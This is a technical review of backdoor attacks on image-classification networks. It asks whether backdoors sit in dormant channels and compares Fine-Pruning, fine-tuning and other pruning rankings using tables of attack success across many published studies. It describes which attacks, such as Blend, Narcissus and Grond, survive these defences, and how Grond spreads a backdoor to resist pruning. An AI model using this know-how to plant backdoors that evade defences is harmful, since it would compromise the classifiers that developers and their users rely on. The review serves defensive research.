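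This shows that some channels contributing to those backdoors were not silent, but the classification leaves out the silent channels that Liu and colleagues had in mind. Deleting a channel that is always zero on clean recordings doesn't change the error on those recordings, so such a channel would count as neither a backdoor channel nor a hybrid. Zhou and colleagues therefore can't rule out that silent channels contributed too.

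### Gradients during unlearning

Lin and colleagues also report larger gradients, but from a different comparison. They used clean unlearning, which changes the weights to increase the error on clean images. Over one pass through the data, they averaged the size of each channel's gradients in the last convolutional layer. Channels in networks with any of four backdoors had larger gradients than channels in a network without one.

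This result has little bearing on the zero-gradient argument, which compares backdoor channels with other channels in the same network. A backdoored network could have large gradients overall and still contain silent channels whose gradients are zero. Unlearning also differs from fine-tuning after the first step because it increases the error, and e with it, so the measurements include states that fine-tuning would never reach.

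They also found that the channels whose weights changed most during clean unlearning tended to change most when triggered images were unlearned instead. A channel that stayed silent on clean images would not have changed during clean unlearning, so the channels most involved in these backdoors must have responded to some clean images, or started to do so as the rest of the network changed. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) describes changes to backdoor weights as a side effect of increasing the error, and argues that unlearning makes backdoor neurons more responsive. Fine-tuning reduces the error, so its objective does not favor these changes.

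The argument also depends on the architecture. Lin and colleagues applied an extra ReLU when they recorded activations from this layer, which suggests that its channels do not normally feed directly into a ReLU, unlike those in the 2018 networks. If so, a channel with a negative sum still passes on a signal and can still have a gradient. Zhu and colleagues measured the same layer in the same architecture, so neither paper tests the strict form of the argument.

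### Surviving without silent channels

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when all its channels are active and have substantial gradients. In the earlier network, the features u and v are equal on every clean input. Suppose they are also positive. The network computes the score 6u − 4v − x₂. The trigger raises u by 1 and lowers v by 1, which adds 6 + 4 = 10 to the score.

On any clean input, u and v are equal, so their weights have identical gradients and fine-tuning changes both by the same amount. If it lowers each by 3, they become 3 and −7, and the trigger still adds 3 + 7 = 10. The difference between the weights, and therefore the trigger's effect, stays at 10 however long the defender fine-tunes on clean data.

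*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) develops a general version of this idea. It treats a network's output as approximately linear in its weights. Under that approximation, the output on a triggered input doesn't change if training on clean data moves the weights at right angles to that output's gradient. They tested this by training a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs (passes through the data), then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and attack success stayed at 100%.

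The angle they measured at the end was about 73 degrees, which they consider close enough to a right angle for a deep network. The cosine of 73 degrees is about 0.3, so some overlap remains, and clean training may slowly wear down some backdoors. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) similarly reports that even after fine-tuning on all the available clean samples, the networks often stayed in a region of weights where the backdoor still worked.

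*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning does remove a backdoor if the error function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point. Neither the silent channel nor the pair of features meets this condition. In both, some change to the weights would disable the trigger without affecting the error on clean data, so there is no gradient to move the weights in that direction during training.

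### Pruning and retraining together

Fine-tuning can also bring a backdoor back. After removing four backdoors by zeroing weights, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on clean images. Clean accuracy recovered to about 91%, but attack success rose from 0% to between 1.7% and 7.6%. Ordinary errors that land on the target class could explain the 1.7%, but the 7.6% is harder to explain that way. *PBP* (2024), which studies malware classifiers, also reports that fine-tuning on clean data often returns a disturbed network to its backdoored behaviour.

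Pruning before fine-tuning also has inconsistent effects. Fine-tuning alone reduced the success rate of a *BadNets* attack to 1.48% in Lin and colleagues' tests and 1.70% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. With pruning first, the rate was 57.13% in Lin and colleagues' tests but only 0.84% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Both groups used the same architecture, image dataset and share of clean data.

A Fine-Pruning result cannot by itself show where a backdoor was. The baseline face attack's 0% success rate after Fine-Pruning could mean that pruning deleted every backdoor channel, or that pruning missed them all and fine-tuning disabled the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone also gave 0%. To locate a backdoor, researchers need to measure attack success after pruning and before any retraining.

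## Does the result hold for later attacks and networks?

The result does not hold for most later attacks. Xu and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning against twelve published attacks, and seven still succeeded more than 70% of the time afterwards. Fine-Pruning stopped or greatly weakened the other five, but so did fine-tuning without pruning. Few tests report the effect of pruning before any retraining. In two tests from 2026 that do, the backdoor either survived or weakened only as the network lost a third of its ordinary accuracy.

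### Twelve attacks on one kind of network

Xu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They normally poisoned 5% of the 50,000 training images. They then applied Fine-Pruning to each backdoored network and, as a separate defence, plain fine-tuning. The table groups the attacks by what the attacker needs to control and gives the success rate under each defence:

| Attack | Trigger or method | Attacker controls | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Fine-tuning alone |
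|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A patch of 3 by 3 pixels | Data | 100% | 71.7% | 44.0% |
| Blend | Faint random noise over the whole image | Data | 100% | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Adap-blend | A faint Hello Kitty picture; some triggered images keep their correct labels | Data | 99.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent | A trigger on images altered to be hard to recognise without it; labels stay correct | Data | 100% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
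| Narcissus | A faint pattern built from features of the target class; labels stay correct | Data | 99.6% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| AdvDoor | A faint pattern computed to push any image towards the target class | Data | 100% | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | Training | 99.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware | A different small pattern for every image | Training | 97.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
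| Bpp | Slightly coarser pixel values | Training | 99.9% | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| SSDT | A varying trigger that works only on chosen classes | Training | 90.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| DFST | Training that stops the network from relying on simple trigger features | Training | 100% | 93.8% | 2.1% |
| DFBA | Edited weights that pass the trigger through one neuron per layer | Weights | 100% | 0.03% | 10.1% |

An attack success rate of around 1% is expected even without a backdoor. A network that misclassifies 8% of images and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes would output the attacker's class about 0.9% of the time.

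The BadNets patch, the closest of the twelve to the Post-it note of 2018, still worked on almost three-quarters of triggered images after Fine-Pruning. The Blend attack was practically unaffected. The customer would not have noticed anything wrong in either case, since the two networks still classified 92.4% and 93.1% of clean images correctly. Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points across all twelve.

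Xu and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning with the default settings of BackdoorBench, a public collection of attack and defence code, but don't report how many channels those settings removed. They give each attack's success rate only after both pruning and retraining, so we can't tell from the table whether pruning disabled the Blend backdoor and retraining then restored it. A full recovery to 99.99% seems unlikely, but earlier experiments found that clean fine-tuning can partly restore a backdoor.

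### Which attacks survive

The attacker's role is a better guide to when Fine-Pruning works than the visibility of the trigger. All six attacks that only alter the training data kept a success rate above 70%. Of the six in which the attacker also runs the training or edits the weights, only DFST did. Visibility does not explain the results, because Fine-Pruning failed against a visible patch and against the faint patterns of Narcissus and AdvDoor, but worked against the faint warping of WaNet.

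*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, and lists WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp as attacks that require control of the training. The inventors of these attacks mostly used that control to hide the trigger from people and from defences that inspect images, rather than to make the backdoor harder to remove. Hiding the trigger this way may have made the backdoor easier to find inside the network.

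Xu and colleagues suggest that this could happen because WaNet and Bpp barely change the pixels, so the network has to develop strong, distinctive internal features to detect the trigger. To test this, they multiplied the features entering the final layer by a mask of values between 0 and 1. They adjusted the mask until the features it kept classified clean images well and the features it removed classified them badly. In networks with the WaNet, input-aware and Bpp backdoors, the removed features gave a much larger error than the kept ones, which suggests that the removed features pointed towards the attacker's class. The gap was smaller for AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend, which survived Fine-Pruning.

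This shows that some backdoors are easier to separate from ordinary classification than others, but not that the separable ones rely on dormant neurons. A feature can be distinctive because it responds far more strongly to the trigger than to clean images, yet still respond to many clean images. The mask also divides features by their effect on the answer, whereas the pruning defence divides them by average activation.

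Narcissus and AdvDoor probably survive pruning because their triggers imitate the target class, so a triggered image can activate the same channels as a genuine image of that class. If the target is "bird", deleting those channels would also make the network worse at recognising birds. Liu and colleagues had to remove the idle channels before training to make triggered and clean images share channels, but this kind of trigger may produce the same overlap through the training data alone.

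That explanation does not apply to Blend, whose random noise looks nothing like a bird, a frog or a truck. But the noise covers the whole image, so it overlaps with everything in it, as the noise in the 2018 speech attack overlapped with the spoken digit. The speech attack also partly survived pruning, though its success rate was 13%, compared with 99.99% for Blend. Neither experiment measured which channels responded to the noise.

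Xu and colleagues also tested their own attack, Grond, which they designed to spread the backdoor through the network. After every pass through the training data, the attacker finds the channels whose weights make them most sensitive to small changes in their input, and replaces those weights with the layer's average. Grond succeeded 98.0% of the time before Fine-Pruning and 99.7% afterwards. When the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the training images, the rate after Fine-Pruning was still 91.0%. Grond is less informative about ordinary backdoors than the other twelve attacks, because they built it to resist pruning.

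### Fine-tuning as a control

The last column of the table shows the results of fine-tuning without pruning, a control that many evaluations of Fine-Pruning lack. Fine-tuning alone reduced all five of the attacks that Fine-Pruning had pushed below 20%, leaving WaNet, Bpp, SSDT and the input-aware attack below 4% and DFBA at 10.1%. There is therefore no reason to credit the pruning for the first four.

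Attacks succeeded less often after fine-tuning alone than after Fine-Pruning in nine of the twelve cases. On average, they succeeded 43% of the time after fine-tuning and 56% after Fine-Pruning, even though Xu and colleagues used only 1% of the training images (500) for fine-tuning and 5% (2,500) for Fine-Pruning.

The comparison is still not quite fair to Fine-Pruning, because fine-tuning alone reduced clean accuracy more, by 2.0 percentage points on average against 0.9 for Fine-Pruning. It may have changed the weights more, removing more of the backdoor but also more of what the network had learned about clean images. Retraining the pruned networks just as aggressively might have given similar results. Isolating the effect of pruning would require fine-tuning pruned and unpruned copies of the same network on the same images, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

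DFST is the most puzzling case. Fine-tuning alone cut its success rate to 2.1%, but after Fine-Pruning, which also ends with fine-tuning, the rate was 93.8%. Fine-tuning alone lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a greater loss of accuracy cannot explain why it worked better. If pruning removed the channels that fine-tuning cannot change, as Liu and colleagues argued, pruning first should have helped or at worst made no difference. Lin and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a BadNets attack. The two defences may have used different retraining settings, or pruning may have left the network in a state where retraining no longer removed the backdoor. The difference could also be due to chance, since Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each combination and no measure of variation between runs.

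DFBA best fits the 2018 claim that backdoors occupy few channels. The attacker edits the weights directly, without training, so that one neuron in each layer passes the trigger's signal to the next. This is about as concentrated as a backdoor can be, and deleting any neuron in the chain breaks it. Fine-Pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 0.03%. But because the attacker chose where to put the backdoor, this result shows only that the defence can work on a concentrated backdoor, not that training produces one. It is also unclear whether pruning removed a neuron from the chain or retraining disabled the chain.

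### Pruning a pretrained encoder

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into features. Developers often download one that somebody else trained and fine-tune it for their own task. *Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor that stays off in the published encoder and turns on when a developer fine-tunes the encoder with clean data. The pruning experiment used a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to sort remote-sensing images into 45 classes. The trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, was meant to make the network answer "parking lot".

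The researchers deleted the least active 20% of channels in every convolutional layer of the network's last two stages. They measured the attack before and after retraining, which makes the two effects visible separately. These are averages over five runs:

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by the developer, no pruning | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Fine-tuned, then pruned | 61.7% | 20.1% |
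| Fine-tuned, pruned, fine-tuned again | 92.4% | 47.6% |
| Pruned first, then fine-tuned | 92.2% | 60.5% |

Pruning cut attack success by about three-quarters and clean accuracy by about a third. The pruned network gets four in ten clean images wrong, and damage that severe would by itself make it miss the attacker's target more often. The deleted channels could also have mattered particularly to the backdoor. Deleting a random 20% of channels from the same layers would have shown how much of the drop in attack success came from choosing dormant ones.

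A second round of fine-tuning restored the clean accuracy but also raised the attack's success rate from 20.1% to 47.6%. The deleted channels had contributed to the backdoor but were not essential to it, since the remaining channels could carry the trigger's signal after retraining.

The complete treatment was partially successful, reducing the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 47.6% with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison did not include a network given the second round of fine-tuning without the pruning, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

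The timing of pruning also mattered. When the developer pruned the encoder before the first fine-tuning, the attack later reached an average success rate of 60.5%, well below the 87.1% reached without pruning. The 95% confidence interval is wide, about 15 points on either side, but even its upper end is below 87.1%. The trigger had almost no effect at the time of pruning, with a success rate of 0.01%, yet deleting quiet channels weakened the backdoor that developed afterwards. Some of the hidden backdoor was therefore probably in channels that clean images used little.

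### Spiking networks and transformers

The clearest test of pruning without retraining comes from spiking networks, which work differently from the networks of 2018. Each neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs over a series of time steps. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and starts again; otherwise it stays silent. *Temporal Poisoning* describes backdoors triggered by a change in timing. A camera records brightness changes as separate events, and the attacker shifts those events in time without adding or removing any.

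When the researchers pruned neurons up to a four-point loss of clean accuracy, the attack's success rate did not change in three of the six combinations of data and network, and fell by an average of 12 to 28 percentage points in the others. They do not report how many neurons they deleted before stopping, so the results can't be compared with the figures of 68% to 82% from the 2018 experiments.

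*Temporal Poisoning* attributes the failure to the poisoned recordings' correct labels. The attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so, according to the paper, the network learns the trigger together with the ordinary features of that class and in the same neurons. This is plausible, but the researchers did not check which neurons responded to the trigger. The ResNet-18 results also suggest that correct labels are not the deciding factor. Narcissus and the label-consistent attack, which keep the correct labels, survived Fine-Pruning at 97% and 94%, but Blend, which changes the labels of poisoned images, survived at 99.99%.

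There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to convolutional channels. First, the deleted units were single neurons in a fully connected layer or a transformer block. Second, a spiking neuron can output at most one spike per time step, whereas a ReLU channel has no upper limit, so a trigger in a spiking network has less room to stand out through high activation.

The third reason is that training can still change an idle spiking neuron, unlike a silent ReLU channel. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so its output has no useful gradient and training needs a substitute. In these experiments the substitute was 1 / (1 + (π(H − 1))²), where H is the neuron's accumulated input and 1 is the firing threshold. This equals 1 at the threshold and is still about 0.09 when the neuron has no accumulated input, so training on ordinary data may put a neuron that never fires to use.

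Transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, have no convolutional channels in their attention layers, so a defender must first decide what to prune. When Xu and colleagues adapted Grond to transformers, they treated each attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, as the equivalent of a neuron. They tested fine-tuning on these networks but not dormancy pruning. After fine-tuning alone, the attack still worked between 97.5% and 99.8% of the time in four transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and 99.9% of the time in ResNet-101, a much larger convolutional network than ResNet-18. They attribute this to a stealthy backdoor being easier to plant in a larger model. That would fit the idea that backdoors use spare capacity, but it doesn't show that the capacity is in idle units.

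### Why the numbers disagree

Published results for the same attack differ widely. After Fine-Pruning, a BadNets attack succeeded 0.84% of the time in tests by Zhu and colleagues, 57% in tests by Lin and colleagues and 72% in tests by Xu and colleagues. For triggers blended into the whole image, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* reported a success rate below 10% after deleting 60% of the neurons, while Xu and colleagues found 99.99%. These experiments all rank neurons by their activation on clean inputs but differ in almost everything else.

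The studies differ most obviously in how much the defender prunes. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once accuracy had fallen by a set amount, and the success rates of their three attacks collapsed only after they had removed at least 68% of the layer. A fixed quota of 20% would have left all three backdoors almost intact. *Poison-then-Hide* used that quota, but pruning still had a large effect because it covered many layers at once.

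Losses from pruning successive layers accumulate. The last two stages of a standard ResNet-50 contain 27 convolutional layers, not counting those on its shortcuts. If pruning each layer reduced the network's remaining accuracy by 1.5%, the network would keep 0.985²⁷, or about 66%, of its original accuracy. That is close to the measured fall from 92.9% to 61.7%. Cuts that seem mild in each layer can therefore do more harm together than removing three-quarters of a single layer at the end of the network.

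Modern networks also complicate what it means to delete a channel. In a ResNet, batch normalisation follows each convolution. It subtracts the channel's stored average, divides by the stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Suppose that a channel's raw outputs on clean images average −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the learned factor is 1 and the constant 0.5. The results for three raw outputs are:

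| Raw output of the convolution | After batch normalisation |
|---|---|
| −0.02 (the average) | (−0.02 + 0.02) / 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| −0.01 | (−0.01 + 0.02) / 0.01 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 0 (set by the defender) | (0 + 0.02) / 0.01 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

A defender who ranks channels by their raw outputs would call this one dormant because its outputs are tiny, but after normalisation it passes on values of ordinary size. Setting its raw output to zero fixes the channel at 2.5 after normalisation, for every position in every image, instead of silencing it. *Poison-then-Hide* describes both measuring and zeroing channels at the convolution's output, so these effects may have contributed to its large loss of accuracy. A defender can avoid them by measuring and zeroing channels after normalisation.

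Residual connections can also preserve part of a pruned channel's signal in a ResNet, because each block of layers adds its result to its own input. Suppose a triggered image gives a channel a value of 4 before the last block, and the block's final convolution adds 2, for a total of 6. Deleting that convolution's filter removes only the 2, and the 4 still passes through the residual connection. AlexNet has no residual connections, so when Liu and colleagues deleted a channel from its last convolutional layer, none of that channel's signal reached the classifier. Two papers that prune "the last convolutional layer" can therefore remove very different amounts of the trigger's signal. None of the tests described here measured how much this matters in practice.

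How the backdoored network was trained may also matter. Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent, whereas the 2018 networks were apparently trained with Adam, which tends to leave more channels inactive. When fewer channels are inactive, a backdoor is more likely to share channels with clean images. This would help explain why so many attacks survived, but confirming it would require training the same attack with both optimisers.

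Researchers don't always count successes the same way either. The usual rate in *Poison-then-Hide* includes images that belong to the target class, which the network should assign to that class anyway. The paper therefore also reports a stricter rate, which counts only images from other classes that the trigger switches to the target. The difference is small with 45 classes but can be very large with two. On tissue images labelled "tumor" or "no tumor", an older attack scored 57% by the usual measure and 1.9% by the stricter one. In the CIFAR-10 table, DFBA's 10.1% after fine-tuning is close to 10%, the share of test images in each class. If that test included images from the target class, fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor completely.

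Finally, a single run can mislead. The 20.1% that *Poison-then-Hide* reports after pruning has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 34%. Someone who trained only one network might conclude that pruning nearly removes the backdoor or that a third of it survives.

This kind of disagreement also occurs with other defences. Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen defences against eight attacks, using three datasets, four network architectures and three levels of poisoning, in 122,236 experiments. They found that many defences performed considerably better in some settings than in others, and that most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent overall than two seminal ones. They also note that researchers often test a new defence on only a few attacks, datasets and architectures. Liu and colleagues did this in 2018, using one network for each of three tasks.

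## Are the channels that carry a backdoor the dormant ones?

The channels that carry a backdoor are not necessarily the dormant ones, though nobody seems to have measured this directly. Several defences remove ordinary backdoors by deleting between 0.6% and 5% of a network's channels, which is good evidence that those backdoors depend on few channels. But these defences do not choose channels by how idle they are on clean data, and they often succeed where deleting idle channels fails. The backdoors from several ordinary attacks may therefore depend on a few channels that are not dormant.

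### Trigger-activated change

To find out whether backdoor channels are dormant, one first has to identify them by some other sign. The most direct is trigger-activated change (TAC), which *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) defines as the average distance between a channel's output on an image and its output on the same image with the trigger added. For channel k and N test images:

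TACₖ = (1/N) × Σ ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(δ(x))‖₂

Here x is an image, δ(x) is the same image with the trigger, and Fₖ is the channel's grid of outputs. The double bars mean subtracting the two grids position by position, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The sum runs over all N images.

Suppose two channels, P and Q, each have four positions and output the same value at all of them:

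| | Channel P | Channel Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a clean image | 0.1 | 3 |
| Output with the trigger | 0.2 | 8 |
| TAC | √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 | √(4 × 5²) = 10 |
| Place in the dormancy ranking | Deleted first | Deleted second |

The backdoor depends on how strongly channel Q activates: a unit in the next layer raises the score of the attacker's target class only when Q's output is above 5. Q also helps to classify clean images. The pruning defence deletes channel P first, which doesn't affect the backdoor. If deleting Q would then reduce clean accuracy too much, the defender stops pruning while the backdoor still works.

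A channel that rose from 0 to 5 would have the same TAC as Q. TAC doesn't reflect how active a channel is on clean images, so researchers can use it to identify candidates without assuming they are dormant.

### The channels that stand out in ResNet-18

Xu and colleagues plotted TAC for 512 channels at the end of ResNet-18 networks with common backdoors. A minority of channels had much higher values than the rest. The values in a network without a backdoor were substantially lower, so the change in the pixels alone does not explain the peaks. The activation maps in *BadNets* had no such control.

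Xu and colleagues then deleted every channel whose TAC was above a threshold, for a range of thresholds. For each of ten attacks, at least one threshold gave low attack success and high clean accuracy. This is the direct test of concentration that Liu and colleagues did not report in 2018. Xu and colleagues report the thresholds but not how many channels each one removed, so the test doesn't give a number of channels. They also needed the trigger to find the good thresholds.

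The network could evidently classify clean inputs without the deleted channels, but those channels may still have been active on such inputs. Xu and colleagues did not report their clean activations.

Their own attack, Grond, spreads the backdoor across channels. Few of its channels stood out in the plots, and deleting those with the highest TAC lowered clean accuracy. Adding Grond's spreading step to the other attacks made them more resistant to a pruning defence, especially BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend. Ordinary training therefore seems to concentrate these backdoors, although they can work when less concentrated.

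### Looking for channels that are easy to disturb

A defender without the trigger needs a substitute for TAC. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for channels that cause errors when their weights change slightly. They multiply each channel's weights and bias by separate factors, usually between 0.6 and 1.4, chosen to maximize the error on clean images. Under the same limits, backdoored networks misclassified more images than a network without a backdoor, and they assigned most of those images to the attacker's target class even though no image contained the trigger.

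They then give each channel a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They adjust the masks until the network classifies clean images well both with and without the disturbance, and delete the channels whose masks end up below 0.2. (In networks with batch normalisation, they disturb and mask the learned factor and constant instead.)

Wu and Wang explain their results by assuming that backdoor channels are dormant and that the disturbance activates them. But the method can also find busy channels. Suppose Q's output of 3 comes from weighted inputs of 5 and a bias of −2. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6 gives 7 − 1.2 = 5.8, which is above the threshold of 5, so a clean image now activates the backdoor. The same factors turn on a dormant channel with weighted inputs of 0.5 and a bias of −0.8, giving 0.7 − 0.48 = 0.22. If its bias were −3, the result would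 be 0.7 − 1.8 = −1.1 and the channel would stay off. The method can therefore succeed whether backdoor channels are busy or barely dormant, but this disturbance alone would miss a deeply dormant one.

In a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor, the method deleted 233 of 4,810 neurons, nearly all of them channels, and the attack then worked only 0.46% of the time. Removing a BadNets backdoor also required deleting about 5% of the neurons. The choice of channels mattered more than the number. When Wu and Wang used more steps to optimise a disturbance of the same size, the method deleted 296 neurons, but the Blend attack still worked 31% of the time. The larger set presumably missed some channels in the smaller one.

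Wu and Wang also learned masks from clean error alone, without any disturbance. Deleting just over 5% of the neurons, those with the smallest masks, still stopped the BadNets attack, but clean accuracy began to fall significantly at about the same point. They conclude that this ranking mixed backdoor neurons with neurons needed for ordinary classification. Because it ranks neurons by usefulness on clean images rather than by activity, it is only indirect evidence against the idea that backdoor neurons are dormant.

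In a small network for handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer instead left attack success at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%. One explanation is that a couple of channels detect the trigger and pass the signal to many units, so the same backdoor would look concentrated in one layer and spread out in the next.

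### Comparing distributions and maximum activations

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) examined the values that channels produce before ReLU. Clean and triggered images gave nearly the same distribution in a typical benign channel but formed two separate peaks in a backdoor channel.

The defender cannot see the second hump without triggered images, but batch normalisation leaves a trace of it. During training, the network stores each channel's average and variance over all the training images, including the poisoned ones. The defender calculates the same statistics on clean images and scores the mismatch:

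score = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − 1/2

Here m and s are the stored average and standard deviation, and μ and σ are the same statistics on clean images. Suppose 10% of the training images are poisoned and a channel averages 3 on clean images and 8 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. The stored average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. The stored variance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 3.25, so s is about 1.80. The score is 0.59 + 0.19 − 0.5 = 0.28, compared with 0 for a channel that the trigger doesn't affect.

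A channel that averages −3 on clean images and 2 on triggered ones would also score 0.28. After ReLU, however, its output on clean images is almost always zero, while the first channel is highly active on them.

The defence deletes channels whose scores are more than three standard deviations above the average for their layer. In their main results, Zheng and colleagues don't report how many channels this removes. But at most a tenth of the numbers in any list can be that far above the average, so the defence can never delete more than 51 channels from a layer of 512. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of all seven attacks they tested to about 7% or less and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

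*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* takes nearly the opposite approach to dormancy ranking by deleting channels with high maximum activations. Adding original and reconstructed triggers to clean images increased the maximum more clearly than two other measures of overall activity. Lowering the deletion threshold from 32.3, the highest activation on clean images, to 7 left attack success at 48% and reduced clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. The paper does not report how many of the 128 channels in the last convolutional layer this deleted. A high maximum on triggered images can come from a channel that is dormant on clean images or from a busy one, so this ranking also does not show whether the backdoor channels are dormant.

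The smallest deletions come from two other rankings. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look for channels whose weights are larger than their contribution to clean classification would lead one to expect. They deleted 30 neurons from each ResNet-18, which reduced average attack success across ten attacks from 99% to 4%. Their individual results imply an average loss of only 0.7 points of clean accuracy. The table includes the earlier result from reconstructive pruning for comparison:

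| Ranking | Network | Deleted | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to disturbed weights | ResNet-18, Blend | 233 of 4,810 (4.8%) | 0.46% |
| Sensitivity to disturbed weights | Small digit network | 2 in one layer | 0.43% |
| Weights too large for their clean contribution | ResNet-18, BadNets | 30 of about 4,800 (0.6%) | 0.47% |
| Reconstructive pruning | ResNet-18, BadNets | 41 of about 4,800 (0.9%) | 0.20% |
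| Maximum activation | AlexNet, traffic signs | Not reported | 48.42% |

If a backdoor could run equally well through hundreds of different channels, deleting 30 would not stop it, so these results support concentration.

### Direct comparisons with dormancy ranking

Four studies tested both Fine-Pruning and the adversarial neuron pruning of Wu and Wang on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The success rates afterwards were:

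| Study | BadNets, Fine-Pruning | BadNets, adversarial neuron pruning | Blend, Fine-Pruning | Blend, adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 5.34% | 0.45% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2.97% | 3.53% | 90.92% | 5.03% |
| Li, Jiang and Yi | 25.31% | 1.12% | 76.44% | 0.90% |
| Xu and colleagues | 71.71% | 1.06% | 99.99% | 0.33% |

In each of the four studies, deleting a particular set of channels nearly stopped the Blend attack, but Fine-Pruning left it mostly working. The first three studies gave both defences the same number of clean images, so a shortage of data for Fine-Pruning does not explain the difference.

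Fine-Pruning worked well against BadNets in two of the studies, but the fine-tuning step may explain this rather than the pruning. In Wu and Wang's tests, the attack's success rate was 5.34% after Fine-Pruning, compared with 11.70% after fine-tuning alone at one learning rate and 2.95% at a higher one.

The comparison is also confounded because adversarial neuron pruning can delete channels in every layer, while Fine-Pruning deletes them only in the last convolutional layer. Fine-Pruning could have missed the Blend channels because they were in earlier layers, even if they were dormant. Ruling this out would require ranking the channels in every layer by their activity on clean inputs. The TAC experiment by Xu and colleagues makes this explanation less likely for the attacks it covered, because the channels they plotted, and apparently deleted, were at the end of the network.

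One result suggests that highly active channels can matter to a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one. Fine-Pruning left it with a success rate of 66.82% and adversarial neuron pruning left it with 86.22%, but deleting channels with high maximum activations reduced it to 6.67%. To shift the answer, this backdoor must identify the original class, so it plausibly used channels that clean images activate. Against the six other attacks, however, the same deletion left success rates between 88% and 100%.

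### Three rankings on the same twelve attacks

Xu and colleagues also tested two further rankings on their twelve backdoored networks. Channel-Lipschitz pruning uses no images at all. It calculates from the weights how much each channel's output could change, at most, for a given change in its input, and deletes the channels with the highest limits. Reconstructive pruning makes the network forget how to classify clean images, then restores its accuracy and looks for channels that the recovery silences. Neither ranks channels by their average activation in the original network. Each cell gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets:

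| Attack | Adversarial neuron pruning | Channel-Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% (91.6%) | 49.0% (89.0%) | 13.8% (84.0%) |
| Blend | 0.3% (93.6%) | 0.5% (90.3%) | 58.0% (94.6%) |
| Adap-blend | 67.7% (86.5%) | 99.6% (92.5%) | 1.6% (78.6%) |
| Label-consistent | 24.4% (91.0%) | 0.4% (91.0%) | 33.6% (82.7%) |
| Narcissus | 49.2% (89.8%) | 97.8% (93.2%) | 94.6% (91.1%) |
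| AdvDoor | 28.8% (91.5%) | 6.1% (89.2%) | 44.6% (90.2%) |
| WaNet | 0.5% (91.1%) | 2.1% (91.5%) | 3.2% (92.9%) |
| Input-aware | 0.7% (92.8%) | 0.7% (92.2%) | 0.4% (92.7%) |
| Bpp | 3.0% (93.0%) | 1.9% (93.4%) | 5.8% (92.2%) |
| SSDT | 0.6% (93.9%) | 1.2% (93.7%) | 3.3% (94.0%) |
| DFST | 3.7% (94.6%) | 3.5% (92.4%) | 12.7% (93.3%) |
| DFBA | 9.6% (89.0%) | 9.6% (89.0%) | 0.9% (89.0%) |

On average, the attacks still succeeded 16% of the time after adversarial neuron pruning and 23% after each of the other two, compared with 56% after Fine-Pruning. Seven attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time after Fine-Pruning. Pruning by at least one of these three rankings reduced the success rates of six of them to below 7%. Clean accuracy fell by less than five points for five of the six, but by 14 for Adap-blend. The lowest success rate for the seventh attack, Narcissus, was 49%.

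The three rankings give very different results on individual attacks. Channel-Lipschitz pruning nearly eliminated Blend but left BadNets working half the time, while reconstructive pruning did better on BadNets than on Blend. Reconstructive pruning slightly raised clean accuracy on Blend, so it may have stopped too early. On BadNets it lost nine points of accuracy and still left some of the backdoor, so it must have deleted useful channels while missing others that the backdoor used.

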